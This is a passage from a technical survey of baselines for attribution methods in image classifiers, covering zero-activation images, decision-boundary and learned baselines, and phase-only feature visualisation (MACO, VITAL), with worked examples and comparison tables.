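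A vision transformer normally ends with a layer normalisation, which rescales the activations and adds a learned offset. Adding $c$ to that offset requires no extra operation, so two transformers can give identical answers to every image while their activations have different zero points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, may favour some offsets, but because they are small, not because they represent an absence of features.

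Even with ReLU, the scale of the activations is arbitrary, because multiplying one activation by a positive number and dividing its weights in the head by the same number leaves the logits unchanged. Exact zeros stay zero, but rescaling can change which of two images is closer to zero. For example, if one image produces activations of $(0.1, 0.3)$ and another $(0.2, 0.2)$, the sums of squares are 0.10 and 0.08, so the second image is closer. If we triple the first activation and divide its weights by three, the activations become $(0.3, 0.3)$ and $(0.6, 0.2)$. The sums are then 0.18 and 0.40, so the first image is closer. Since Picard and colleagues minimise this sum of squares, the scale can affect which image they find whenever the optimisation stops short of zero. Dividing each activation by its typical size on the training images would remove this dependence.

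### When an absence counts as evidence

In the three-class example, the logit for "sky" is $1 - h_1 - h_2$. If the activations cannot be negative, the logit and the probability of "sky" are both highest when both activations are zero. The zero-activation image is therefore the best possible example of plain sky for this network. Replacing an entire photograph of sky that has activations of $(0.1, 0.1)$ with the zero-activation image would raise the logit from 0.8 to 1, so the Deletion curve would end higher than it began.

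This happens because the head has negative weights. If detecting wheels lowers the score for "sky", the absence of wheels is evidence for "sky". Finding none of the network's features in an image can therefore provide a good deal of information about it, as a negative test does about a patient.

The same thing can happen before the activations reach the head, where it undermines the second step of the argument. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons whose activation falls when a certain concept appears in the image, and describes them as encoding the absence of that concept. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from the concept and a separate source of positive activation, which can be another concept, an average over the previous layer or a bias. If the source is a bias, the neuron is active when the image is blank and falls to zero only if the image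 contains the concept.

To find out whether ImageNet networks contain such neurons, Hesse and colleagues went through every channel in the last layer before the head. For each one they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The patch was either random or one of the eight that activated the channel least. These are the average activations for two of their networks, where VGG19 is an older convolutional network:

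| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Pasting a random patch into the corner has only a small effect, so most of the drop comes from what the least activating patches contain. Many channels in ResNet-50 seem to respond to both the presence of one class and the absence of a similar one. For instance, a channel that matters for recognising Border Collies becomes less active when the image shows features of a Leonberger, another dog breed.

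A ReLU unit can output zero because the image contains nothing that activates it or because the image contains something that suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues point out that the value after the ReLU is the same in both cases. Optimising an image to bring all activations to zero could therefore add suppressing patterns as well as remove content. The resulting image would contain a great deal for the network, even though it met the definition of an empty image.

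We do not yet know how serious this is for zero-activation images. The experiment started from photographs that strongly activated a channel, so it does not show how many channels are active on a nearly blank image and need suppressing. Suppressing every channel at once is also harder than suppressing one, because the features of a Leonberger that suppress the Border Collie channel will usually activate others. But an optimised pattern does not have to resemble any natural object, so it may avoid this conflict.

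The meaning of zero is even less certain when activation functions can return negative as well as positive numbers. Hesse and colleagues note that a network could then represent the presence of a feature with a positive number and its absence with a negative one, or the other way round. In that case, zero would represent neither presence nor absence.

### The choice of layer

Picard and colleagues define their method for any layer and apply it to the penultimate one. The choice of layer matters because "nothing" means something different at each layer.

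| Where the condition applies | What the image must lack | What the network then outputs |
|---|---|---|
| input pixels, all zero | any colour other than the one zero represents | its answer to a plain image of that colour |
| an earlier layer, all zero | the patterns to which that layer responds | a fixed answer that depends on the biases of all later layers |
| penultimate layer, all zero | the features that the head uses | softmax of $b$ |
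| logits, all equal | any overall preference for a class | equal probabilities |

The first row is the ordinary zero baseline, which applies the same idea to the pixels. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the rows coincide if a network has no biases and all its activation functions return zero for an input of zero, because an image of zeros then produces zeros in every layer, including the logits. The rows differ because of biases. The paper adds that the output for a zero input is often near zero even with biases, and it calls the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary.

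In a network with biases, an image can produce only zeros in an early layer and still activate the penultimate one, because a ReLU unit that receives only zeros outputs its own bias if that is positive. The penultimate layer can also be all zeros while earlier layers are active. The image may be full of edges and textures that the early layers respond to, as long as these do not combine into any feature that the head uses. A zero-activation image therefore need not look blank to a person.

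Using an earlier layer would rule out more of these edges and textures, but it would not eliminate suppression. Hesse and colleagues repeated their patch test on the first three blocks of ResNet-50 and found suppression in all of them. Compared with a random patch, the least activating patches reduced activation by a factor of about three in the first block and about five in the last layer before the head, with smaller effects in between.

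After choosing a layer, one must still choose which activations to use as the reference. *Best of both worlds* (2021), which computes attributions at a hidden layer, lists several "uninformative" baselines, including the activations produced by a white image, by noise or by the average training image, and activations chosen to make the output as uncertain as possible. The paper mostly uses the white image, so its baseline again depends on what looks empty to a person.

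For Deletion and Insertion, which measure only the network's output, the penultimate layer has the clear advantage of being the last point at which the features are still separate. In the logits, a strong feature for one class and an equally strong feature for another can cancel out, so an image that shows half a car and half a bird may look neutral. In the penultimate layer of a network with ReLU activations, the same image cannot look empty, because the activations for wheels and feathers would both be well above zero.

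## Other baselines computed from the network

Setting the penultimate activations to zero is one way to derive a baseline from a network. Researchers have also looked for an input that leaves the network undecided, for pixel values that stop the parts of an image from interacting, or for the baseline that produces the best-scoring map.

### Baselines that leave the network undecided

Suppose a bank refuses credit whenever a model puts the risk of default above 50%. The decision changes at 50%, so that value is a natural zero point. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo and colleagues call such a threshold the neutrality value $\alpha$ and look for a baseline for which the model outputs $\alpha$.

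They use the baseline to compute Shapley values, which divide the difference in output between baseline and input among the features. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature $j$ switches. The Shapley value of $j$ is the average of this change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(G(x_{S \cup \{j\}}) - G(x_S)\big)$$

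Here $P$ is the set of all features, $G$ is the network, and $x_S$ is the input with every feature outside $S$ at its baseline value.

Usually, infinitely many inputs have an output of exactly $\alpha$. To choose among them, Izzo and colleagues require every feature to be at the same quantile of its own values, counted in the direction that raises the output. In a network with a single layer, they set each feature with a positive weight to its $p$-th quantile and the others to their $(1-p)$-th. The output rises from its minimum to its maximum as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so some $p$ gives $\alpha$, and the algorithm increases $p$ in small steps until the output is close enough to $\alpha$. For example, if two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with weights 3 and −1 and no bias, the logit is $3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$. If $\alpha$ is a probability of one half, the logit must be zero, so $p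 = 0.25$ and the baseline is $(0.25, 0.75)$.

For deeper networks, the method treats every unit as a single-layer network and works backwards from the output, which gives a separate baseline for each chain of units. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units and one output has a million baselines. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, so the method is infeasible for an image network such as ResNet50.

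Izzo and colleagues tested their neutral baseline on 100 synthetic datasets with five features each and on records of credit card clients with 23 features. Only their baseline made the network's confidence fall steadily to zero in all the data as they replaced more features. Reaching zero is weak evidence for the baseline, because replacing every feature leaves only the baseline, which they had chosen to have zero confidence. In a more independent test, they removed the features ranked highest, retrained the network and measured the loss in performance. The neutral baseline did best on the credit card data. On the synthetic data, averaging over baselines drawn from the dataset did best, followed by a zero baseline and then the neutral baseline.

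With 1,000 classes, an undecided network would give each class a probability of 0.1%. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, found that VGG19 gives a black image 7.6% for "matchstick", 5.7% for "nematode" and 3% for "digital clock". Perhaps the training photographs of all three tend to have dark backgrounds. To correct this, they treat the pixels of the black image as trainable weights and minimise

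$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_0$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ measures how far the output is from equal probabilities, and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the mean squared change in the pixels. The paper sets $\lambda = 0.9$. Of three choices for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, the largest deviation of any single class worked best. The target can also be an uneven distribution, so the procedure could aim for the base rates of an unbalanced training set.

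The trained image still looked black. Its pixel values lay between −5 and 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 255, so some were slightly below the valid range. The class probabilities now ranged from 0.01% to 0.36%, a much flatter distribution than before, though not uniform. Lerma and Lucas compared heatmaps for one photograph of a set of picks and saw almost no difference.

Such a small change in the pixels resembles an adversarial perturbation. It cancels the network's bias toward the matchstick class but leaves the image just as black, so Integrated Gradients would still give almost no credit to the black parts of an object. The result also depends on the starting image, because the second term of the loss keeps the pixels close to it. Starting from grey would give an almost grey baseline with a similarly flat output, and the loss provides no basis for choosing between the two baselines.

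### The nearest undecided input

In a task with two classes, the undecided inputs form the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of one half. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso and colleagues recommend the boundary point closest to the input, provided it lies within the data. They argue from the fact that Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the boundary is curved, a line from a distant boundary point may cross it again, and the sum then mixes gradients from two different parts of the boundary. A line from the closest point cannot cross the boundary again, because the crossing would be even closer to the input.

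Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, finds boundary points as follows:

1. Start from a data point and compute the network's probability for each class.
2. Pick a random training example of the less probable class.
3. Move towards it by a fraction of the distance. The fraction is larger the further the probability is from one half, and an optional factor shrinks it at every step.
4. Repeat until the probability is one half, within a tolerance.

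The user runs the search many times and takes the closest of the resulting boundary points. Morasso and colleagues prove that the steps become zero only on the boundary. This does not prove that the search reaches the boundary, because shrinking steps can add up to less than the distance to it.

Morasso and colleagues tested the search on synthetic data with two and three features and on 2,500 simulated brain images, in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. With two features, the points it found matched the boundary computed by SplineCAM, an exact method for small problems. The closest boundary point gave only positive attributions, while a more distant baseline gave both positive and negative ones. They regard the positive signs as an advantage, particularly in medicine, where a doctor wants to know whether a larger value points towards the disease.

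On the linear model from earlier, the signs are positive by construction. The closest boundary point to $x$ lies in the direction of the weights, so $x - x' = f(x)\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$, and Integrated Gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

A square cannot be negative, so no attribution is negative when the output is positive. Each pixel's share of the total is also the same for every such input. With weights $(3, 1)$, the first pixel always receives 90%, so the input $(2, 1)$ gets 6.3 and 0.7, and the input $(1, 5)$ gets 7.2 and 0.8. A zero baseline gives the second input 3 and 5, because its second pixel contributes more. Attributions from the closest-point baseline therefore show which change to the input would most easily reverse the decision, and in a linear model the direction of that change depends only on the weights.

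The evidence does not cover photographs or more than two classes. Moving a photograph towards random training examples produces weighted averages of photographs, which look like double exposures, so it is hard to meet the condition that the baseline must lie within the data.

### Parts that no longer act together

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, define absence by how the parts of an input act together. Suppose a network recognises a bird's head only when the forehead, eyes and beak are all visible. Masking the forehead should cancel the head's whole contribution. If the filler is a blur that leaves a faint forehead, some of the contribution remains, and the eyes and beak appear to have produced it alone. Black squares over all three parts can cause the opposite problem, because together they may form a black line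 that the network recognises as something new.

To measure such effects, let $v(x_T)$ be the output when only the parts in $T$ are visible and the rest are at their baseline values. The effect of a set $S$, beyond what its smaller subsets explain, is

$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

Ren and colleagues call these sets causal patterns and define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest patterns with a noticeable effect. They illustrate this with the function $w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ and the input $(3, 4)$, for which the output is $w$:

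| Baseline | Effect of no parts | Of $p$ alone | Of $q$ alone | Of both together | Shapley values of $p$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | $w$ | $w/2$, $w/2$ |
| (1, 1) | $2w$ | $-4w$ | $-3w$ | $6w$ | $-w$, 0 |

The effects add up to $w$ in both rows. With the baseline $(2, 3)$, a single pattern accounts for the output, and its effect is divided between the two features. The baseline $(1, 1)$ splits the same function into four patterns and gives $p$ a negative score.

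Counting the patterns directly would require the network's output for every possible combination of parts. To reduce the computation, Ren and colleagues instead penalise effects that appear when few parts are visible, because a wrong baseline tends to split one large pattern into many small ones. One version of the penalty measures how much the penultimate layer's activations change when another part appears. Picard and colleagues also use this layer, but they minimise the activations themselves rather than changes in them.

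The definition only makes sense across many inputs. For a single image, the image itself would be an ideal baseline, since masking would change nothing and no parts would interact. Summing the objective over a dataset and learning one baseline for all of it avoids this.

To compare fillers, they masked random squares in 20 MNIST and 20 CIFAR10 images and added up the strength of the remaining and new patterns. The table shows this sum, minus the value for white noise, as a fraction of the original strength. Lower values are better. The conditional filler draws values that fit the visible parts of the image.

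| Dataset | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline should do best on this measure, because its training minimises something very close to it. More surprisingly, masking squares of an MNIST digit with zeros left more interaction than the intact digit had.

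Better evidence comes from functions whose correct baselines are known. On 100 synthetic functions, about 98% of the learned baseline values were correct, although the true values were 0 or 1 and any value within 0.5 of the true one counted as correct. On another set of published functions, 87% to 92% were correct. Ren and colleagues also built a decision tree for MNIST whose structure determines the correct Shapley values. With the learned baseline, 96.8% of the Shapley values were correct, compared with 93.0% with a baseline of zero.

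The paper lists as a shortcoming that the method requires a lot of computation, and its image experiments use small pictures. The definition also assumes that the explanation with the fewest patterns is the true one, which the paper justifies by Occam's razor. But a network may well combine parts of its input in a complicated way, and a baseline that makes it look simple would then be misleading.

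### The same answer from different pixels

A baseline can also leave the network's answer unchanged. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, compute one for each image so that every pixel differs from the original by at least $\delta$, while the logits stay almost the same:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert F(x) - F(x')\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_i - x'_i| \ge \delta \ \text{for every pixel } i$$

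The constraint removes the blind spot of a black baseline, since no pixel in the image can match the baseline. The logits are kept the same because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it applies different weights in different regions of inputs. Akhtar and Jalwana argue that an attribution should reflect the weights that apply at the image, not those of other regions the path crosses.

The paper's example has two pixels. When both are above 1, the output is $4x_1 + x_2 + 2$, and when both are at most 1, it is $x_1 + 4x_2 + 1$. For the input $(1.5, 1.5)$, most of the path from zero lies in the lower region, and Integrated Gradients gives 3 and 4.5, ranking the second pixel higher. For $(4, 4)$, it gives 13 and 7, which reverses the order. (The paper prints different figures, but they show the same reversal.) From the baseline $(3, 3)$, which is in the upper region, the attributions for $(4,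 4)$ are 4 and 1, the same as the weights there.

They add that any baseline in the same region gives this ratio of 4 to 1, but that is true only if both pixels differ from the baseline by the same amount. With the baseline $(3, 2)$, the attributions for $(4, 4)$ are 4 and 2, a ratio of 2 to 1. Similar logits also don't guarantee that the baseline lies in the same region as the image, so the algorithm only approximates the condition that the argument depends on.

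The search starts from a blurred copy of the image. It takes small gradient steps that bring the logits closer to the original, pushes away any pixel that comes within $\delta$ of its original value, and clips the result to the valid range. When adding up the gradients along the path, the method keeps only those that have the same sign as the gradient at the image and a smaller size. Akhtar and Jalwana evaluated it on 2,500 ImageNet images by Insertion minus Deletion:

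| Method | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.371 | 0.504 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients, average colour of the image | 0.465 | 0.549 | 0.339 |
| New gradient filter, black baseline | 0.381 | 0.511 | 0.255 |
| New filter, one computed baseline | 0.525 | 0.619 | 0.360 |
| New filter, three computed baselines | 0.531 | 0.623 | 0.402 |

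The filter alone hardly helps, so most of the improvement comes from the computed baseline. But switching from black to the image's average colour, which requires no search, gives more than half of the improvement on ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

The main weakness of this baseline is that completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference in output, which is almost zero here. Without the filter, positive and negative attributions would have to nearly cancel, and the map would explain why the network gives nearly the same output for two different images. The filter discards part of the path, so the attributions no longer have to add up to this difference, but their values also lose the clear meaning that completeness gave them. This baseline would be useless as a filler for Deletion, since replacing the whole image with it would leave the class score almost unchanged.

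### Baselines chosen for the score

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025) observe in *BEE* that researchers don't agree on a baseline or on a score. Their method, Baseline Exploration-Exploitation, learns which baselines do well on a given score. It applies a form of Integrated Gradients to the activations of a late layer, with five types of baseline: a constant, a blur, uniform noise, normal noise around the actual activations, and the activations of training images.

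During training on 5,000 images, the method repeatedly picks a type of baseline, draws a baseline of that type, makes a map and scores the map. Types whose maps score well become more likely to be picked for similar images. For a new image, the method draws eight baselines, makes a map from each and keeps the map with the best score. An optional step continues the learning on the new image.

The table gives results for ResNet101 as percentages. The figures for the last layer and for 64 draws come from the appendix to the preprint, *BEE* (2024).

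| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients on the pixels | 39.87 | 13.49 |
| Integrated Gradients on the last layer | 47.53 | 13.72 |
| BEE, 8 draws | 51.15 | 11.19 |
| BEE with learning on each image, 8 draws | 51.73 | 10.42 |
| BEE with learning on each image, 64 draws | 53.75 | 8.01 |

Moving from the pixels to the last layer accounts for about two thirds of the Insertion gain at eight draws. It does not improve Deletion, so the gain there must come from the rest of the method, mainly the choice among baselines.

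Tuning a baseline to the Deletion score works for someone who wants the map with the lowest Deletion score for a particular image, because the selected map does have that score. Using the same score as evidence that the method explains networks better than its rivals is a problem, because BEE keeps the best of eight maps while a rival that produces one map has one attempt. If the candidates' scores followed a normal distribution, the best of eight would on average be 1.4 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 64 would be 2.3 better. Some improvement with more draws would therefore appear even if none of the baseline types had anything to do with missing content.

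Barkan and colleagues include a partial control that draws baselines evenly from the five types and also keeps the best map. It scores clearly worse than the learned mixture, so learning which baselines to draw improves the score. However, the control cannot show whether a better score means a better explanation. Testing that would require giving every rival method the same number of attempts, for instance by using maps from eight different baselines.

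They also tune the method separately for each of the eight scores they report, so no single map produced all the results in a row of their tables. They name this as a limitation, since people usually want one explanation that does well on several scores. The best baseline also varies with the score. Uniform noise produced the best map for 51% of images under Deletion, while normal noise led under Insertion with 41%. The network and the task were the same, so this difference reveals something about the scores but little about what counts as missing for the network.

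Choosing a map by its score on a test also favors maps that exploit the test's faults. Barkan and colleagues' Deletion test sets pixels to zero. If the network treats the growing black area as evidence against the class, a map that creates this area early gets a good score. They report the same trends with other fillers. This is reassuring if they kept the maps fixed while changing the filler, but if they selected new maps for each filler, it only shows that maps can be tuned to each one. It would be fairer to choose the map with one score and evaluate it with a different kind of test, such as retraining the network without the highest-ranked pixels.

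The same caution applies, less strongly, to baselines that researchers optimise for a property and then evaluate by the same property. Izzo and colleagues set the output to neutral and then measure whether confidence reaches zero, and Ren and colleagues penalise interactions and then measure them. The caution also applies to the zero-activation image, because Picard and colleagues measure the removal of information by the fall in the logits, and zero activations reduce the logits to the head's bias. Tuning the image to favour any attribution method would be the more serious problem when the baseline is part of the test, and they did not do this.

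### How the baselines compare

Picard and colleagues argue that a baseline should depend on the network, so that it does not push images far from what the network has learned. They also argue that it should not depend on the image, because that could introduce bias. Of the other methods, only the neutral-value and uniform-output baselines always meet both conditions. Neither controls whether the pixels together resemble a photograph. The zero-activation image does so only in part, by fixing its Fourier magnitudes and searching only over the phases.

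| Baseline | What is set to neutral | Depends on the input image? | Depends on the class? | Enforces natural image statistics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral value (Izzo and colleagues) | the output, at a decision threshold | no | yes, through the threshold | no, only the range of each feature by itself |
| Uniform output (Lerma and Lucas) | all class probabilities, made equal | no | no | no, it stays close to a starting image |
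| Nearest boundary point (Morasso and colleagues) | the choice between two classes | yes | yes, through the pair of classes | only indirectly, by mixing training examples |
| Learned absence (Ren and colleagues) | interactions between parts | optional | in one version of the penalty | no |
| Same logits (Akhtar and Jalwana) | nothing; the output stays the same | yes | no, it matches all logits | no, though it starts from a blur |
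| Learned for a score (Barkan and colleagues) | nothing; the score decides | yes | yes, through the map and its score | no |
| Zero-activation image (Picard and colleagues) | the penultimate activations, at zero | no | no | in part, through fixed Fourier magnitudes |

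## How the image is made by changing only its phase

Picard and colleagues use *feature visualisation* to search for an image that leaves the penultimate layer at zero. This family of methods computes an image from a network instead of picking one from a dataset, usually to activate some part of the network as strongly as possible. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called MACO, which shifts the waves that make up an image by changing their phase, but keeps their strengths fixed. Picard and colleagues kept this restriction but looked for an image that activates the layer as little as possible. The restriction prevents the image from filling with noise, but it also rules out some obvious candidates for an empty image, such as uniform grey.

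### Why free pixels turn into noise

Feature visualisation changes an image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would affect a chosen response, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the possible targets: a single neuron, a channel (one feature at every position), a whole layer, or the logit or probability of a class. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* explains that starting from noise is useful because pixels change only to raise the activation, so the picture is evidence about what causes the response.

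In general, the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \mathcal{L}(x) - \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the response, $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty on unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the result usually looks like static.

An image has so many pixels that small changes to each can add up to a large change in a class logit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the gradient of the logit with respect to each value has a size of 0.01. Changing every value by 0.02 in the direction that raises the logit would then raise it by about 30, although a change of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 is barely visible. The gradients of neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs, so the changes form a high-frequency pattern, meaning one that varies from one pixel to the next. *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs*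 (Cadena, 2018) compares such patterns to adversarial ones.

A search for zero activations has the same weakness. It could start from a photograph of a dog and add a faint pattern that cancels the activations but leaves the dog visible. Lerma and Lucas's trained black image was a mild case of this, since tiny changes to its pixels flattened the class probabilities.

Fel and colleagues review the earlier remedies. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at every step, reduces the noise but also removes real edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces without smoothing across edges, preserves more of them. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image at each step favours patterns that survive such changes. Restricting the search to images that a generative network can produce gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which features come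 from the classifier and which from the generator. A baseline made this way would contain features supplied by the generator, which defeats the purpose of computing it from the classifier.

### Magnitude and phase in a row of four pixels

The Fourier transform turns $N$ pixel values $x_n$ into $N$ complex coefficients, and its inverse turns them back:

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}, \qquad x_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X_k\,e^{2\pi i kn/N}$$

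Each coefficient describes one wave and has the form $X_k = r_k e^{i\varphi_k}$, where $r_k$ is the wave's magnitude (its strength) and $\varphi_k$ is its phase (its position). An image's waves run in two dimensions, but a row of four pixels is enough to show how this works.

Let the coefficients be $4$, $2e^{i\varphi}$, $2$ and $2e^{-i\varphi}$. The first is the sum of the pixels. The second belongs to a wave that completes one cycle over the row, and the third to a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. The fourth mirrors the second with the opposite phase, which makes the pixel values come out as real numbers. Only $\varphi$ is free, and the inverse transform gives

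$$x = (1.5 + \cos\varphi,\;\; 0.5 - \sin\varphi,\;\; 1.5 - \cos\varphi,\;\; 0.5 + \sin\varphi)$$

| Phase $\varphi$ | Pixels | Mean | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 7 |
| π/2 | (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 7 |

The first row of pixels has one bright pixel among darker ones, and the second has one dark pixel among brighter ones. The two rows have identical magnitudes, so they differ only in phase.

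People seem to recognise objects mainly by phase. Fel and colleagues cite five studies in support, the earliest being *The importance of phase in signals* (Oppenheim and Lim, 1981). The classic demonstration combines the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, and the result looks like the photograph that supplied the phases. Magnitude also matters for at least some tasks. The title of another of the five studies, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), describes rapid scene categorisation as "an amplitude-based process" (amplitude is another word for magnitude). This evidence concerns human vision, and a network may use phase and magnitude in different proportions.

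### From the whole spectrum to the phase alone

Olah and colleagues optimised the Fourier coefficients of the image instead of its pixels. As Fel and colleagues describe the method, it multiplies each coefficient $z_k$ by a weight $w_k$ that is larger for low frequencies, and then applies the inverse transform:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

The weights affect how fast each frequency grows, but they don't exclude any image, because $z_k$ can become as large as necessary. The gradient with respect to $z_k$ contains the factor $w_k$, and the resulting change in $z_k$ is multiplied by $w_k$ again when the image is computed. With plain gradient ascent, a low frequency with weight 10 therefore grows 100 times as fast as a high frequency with weight 1, if their gradients are otherwise equal.

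The high frequencies still grow, but more slowly. Fel and colleagues used this method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes by maximising the class logits of a vision transformer, then averaged the magnitudes of the results. The images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The problem did not appear in older networks such as VGG, and Fel and colleagues suspect that the weights no longer limit the high frequencies in very deep networks.

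MACO sets the amount of each frequency in advance. It computes the average magnitude over a collection of natural images such as ImageNet, once and for all, and optimises only the phases:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|, \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\,\mathcal{L}\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)$$

Here $\tau$ randomly crops the image and adds random noise. Changing only the phase halves the number of quantities to optimise and makes the penalty $\mathcal{R}$ and its weight $\lambda$ unnecessary. High-frequency noise cannot build up because the high frequencies cannot get stronger.

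Random phases combined with the magnitudes of photographs give a cloudy texture, so matching the magnitudes is not enough to make an image look like a photograph. Changing only the phases also weakens the argument that every changed pixel matters, because changing one phase moves a wave across the whole image, including pixels that the network ignores. To compensate, MACO adds up the gradients at each pixel during the search and makes the pixels with small gradients transparent in the finished picture.

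### How good MACO's images are

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the method of Olah and colleagues ("Fourier" in the table) and with optimising the pixels directly. They maximised the logits of 500 ImageNet classes in three networks. Plausibility is the distance between a visualisation and the nearest photographs of its class, measured in the network's activations. FID compares the set of visualisations with photographs. Lower values are better for both.

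| Network | Plausibility: MACO | Fourier | Pixels | FID: MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 | 1815 | 1866 | 231 | 250 | 247 |
| ViT | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 | 242 | 258 | 269 |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 | 1837 | 1933 | 313 | 318 | 346 |

MACO reduces the plausibility score by 19% to 40% compared with Fourier, but FID by only 2% to 8%. It improves much more on how often other networks recognise the images. Six other classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of MACO's ResNetV2 visualisations to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of Fourier's.

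In an experiment, 174 people each saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and guessed which would activate a given class more strongly. Seeing MACO's visualisations roughly doubled the odds of a correct guess compared with seeing none. The Fourier visualisations made no significant difference.

An ablation on FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes, helps separate the effect of fixing the magnitudes from the effects of the other changes. Each of the first four rows removes one more part of MACO. The plausibility scores are on a different scale from those above, so they are comparable only within this table.

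| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without the transparency, crops and noise, MACO differs from Fourier mainly in its fixed magnitude, which improves plausibility by only 4% (707.3 against 735.9) and makes FID slightly worse. Much of MACO's advantage therefore depends on the crops and the noise. Removing transparency worsens plausibility by 46 points, more than the 27 points for removing noise, although Fel and colleagues conclude that transparency hardly affects the scores. A baseline cannot use transparency in any case, because every pixel needs a value.

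The last column shows that MACO reaches a logit more than twice as high without the crops and noise. If the same holds for a search that lowers activations, crops and noise would make the image more natural but leave its activations further from zero.

### VITAL and the scale of the image

Newer methods produce more recognisable pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the image's activations to those of 50 real images instead of maximising them. For each channel, it sorts the activations of each reference image from low to high and averages the sorted lists. It then pulls the lowest activation of the new image towards the lowest reference value, the next lowest towards the next, and so on. If a channel has activations (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the sorted reference is (0.1, 0.5, 0.6), the targets are (0.1, 0.6, 0.5). This loss discourages pictures that repeat the same eye many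 times, because they would have too many high activations.

The table gives the percentage of visualisations assigned to the intended class, first by the network that produced them and then by CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text.

| Network | Own network: Fourier | MACO | VITAL | CLIP: Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
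| DenseNet121 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |

VITAL scores far higher, and it took about 40 seconds per image, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO. VITAL's near-perfect score on the original network comes partly from matching that network's activations. The CLIP score is more independent of that network, as are the ratings of 58 people, who also preferred VITAL.

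MACO's 29.4% on ResNet50 is surprisingly low, given that six other networks recognised most of its ResNetV2 images in the earlier study. The two studies used different versions of the network, and Görgün and colleagues ran MACO with smaller images and with Adam instead of NAdam as the optimiser. The crops may be another cause, because the network receives enlarged pieces of the image during the search but the whole image in this test. When Görgün and colleagues increased the image size from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the accuracy on ResNet50 fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. Similarly, if a baseline is made through crops, the network might be inactive on the enlarged pieces but respond to the whole image.

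VITAL cannot simply replace MACO for making a baseline, because it needs reference photographs and every photograph has content. One could match the early layers to ordinary photographs and set only the penultimate layer to zero. This would control the image's textures more closely than fixed magnitudes do, but the result would depend on the choice of photographs.

### The search for zero activations

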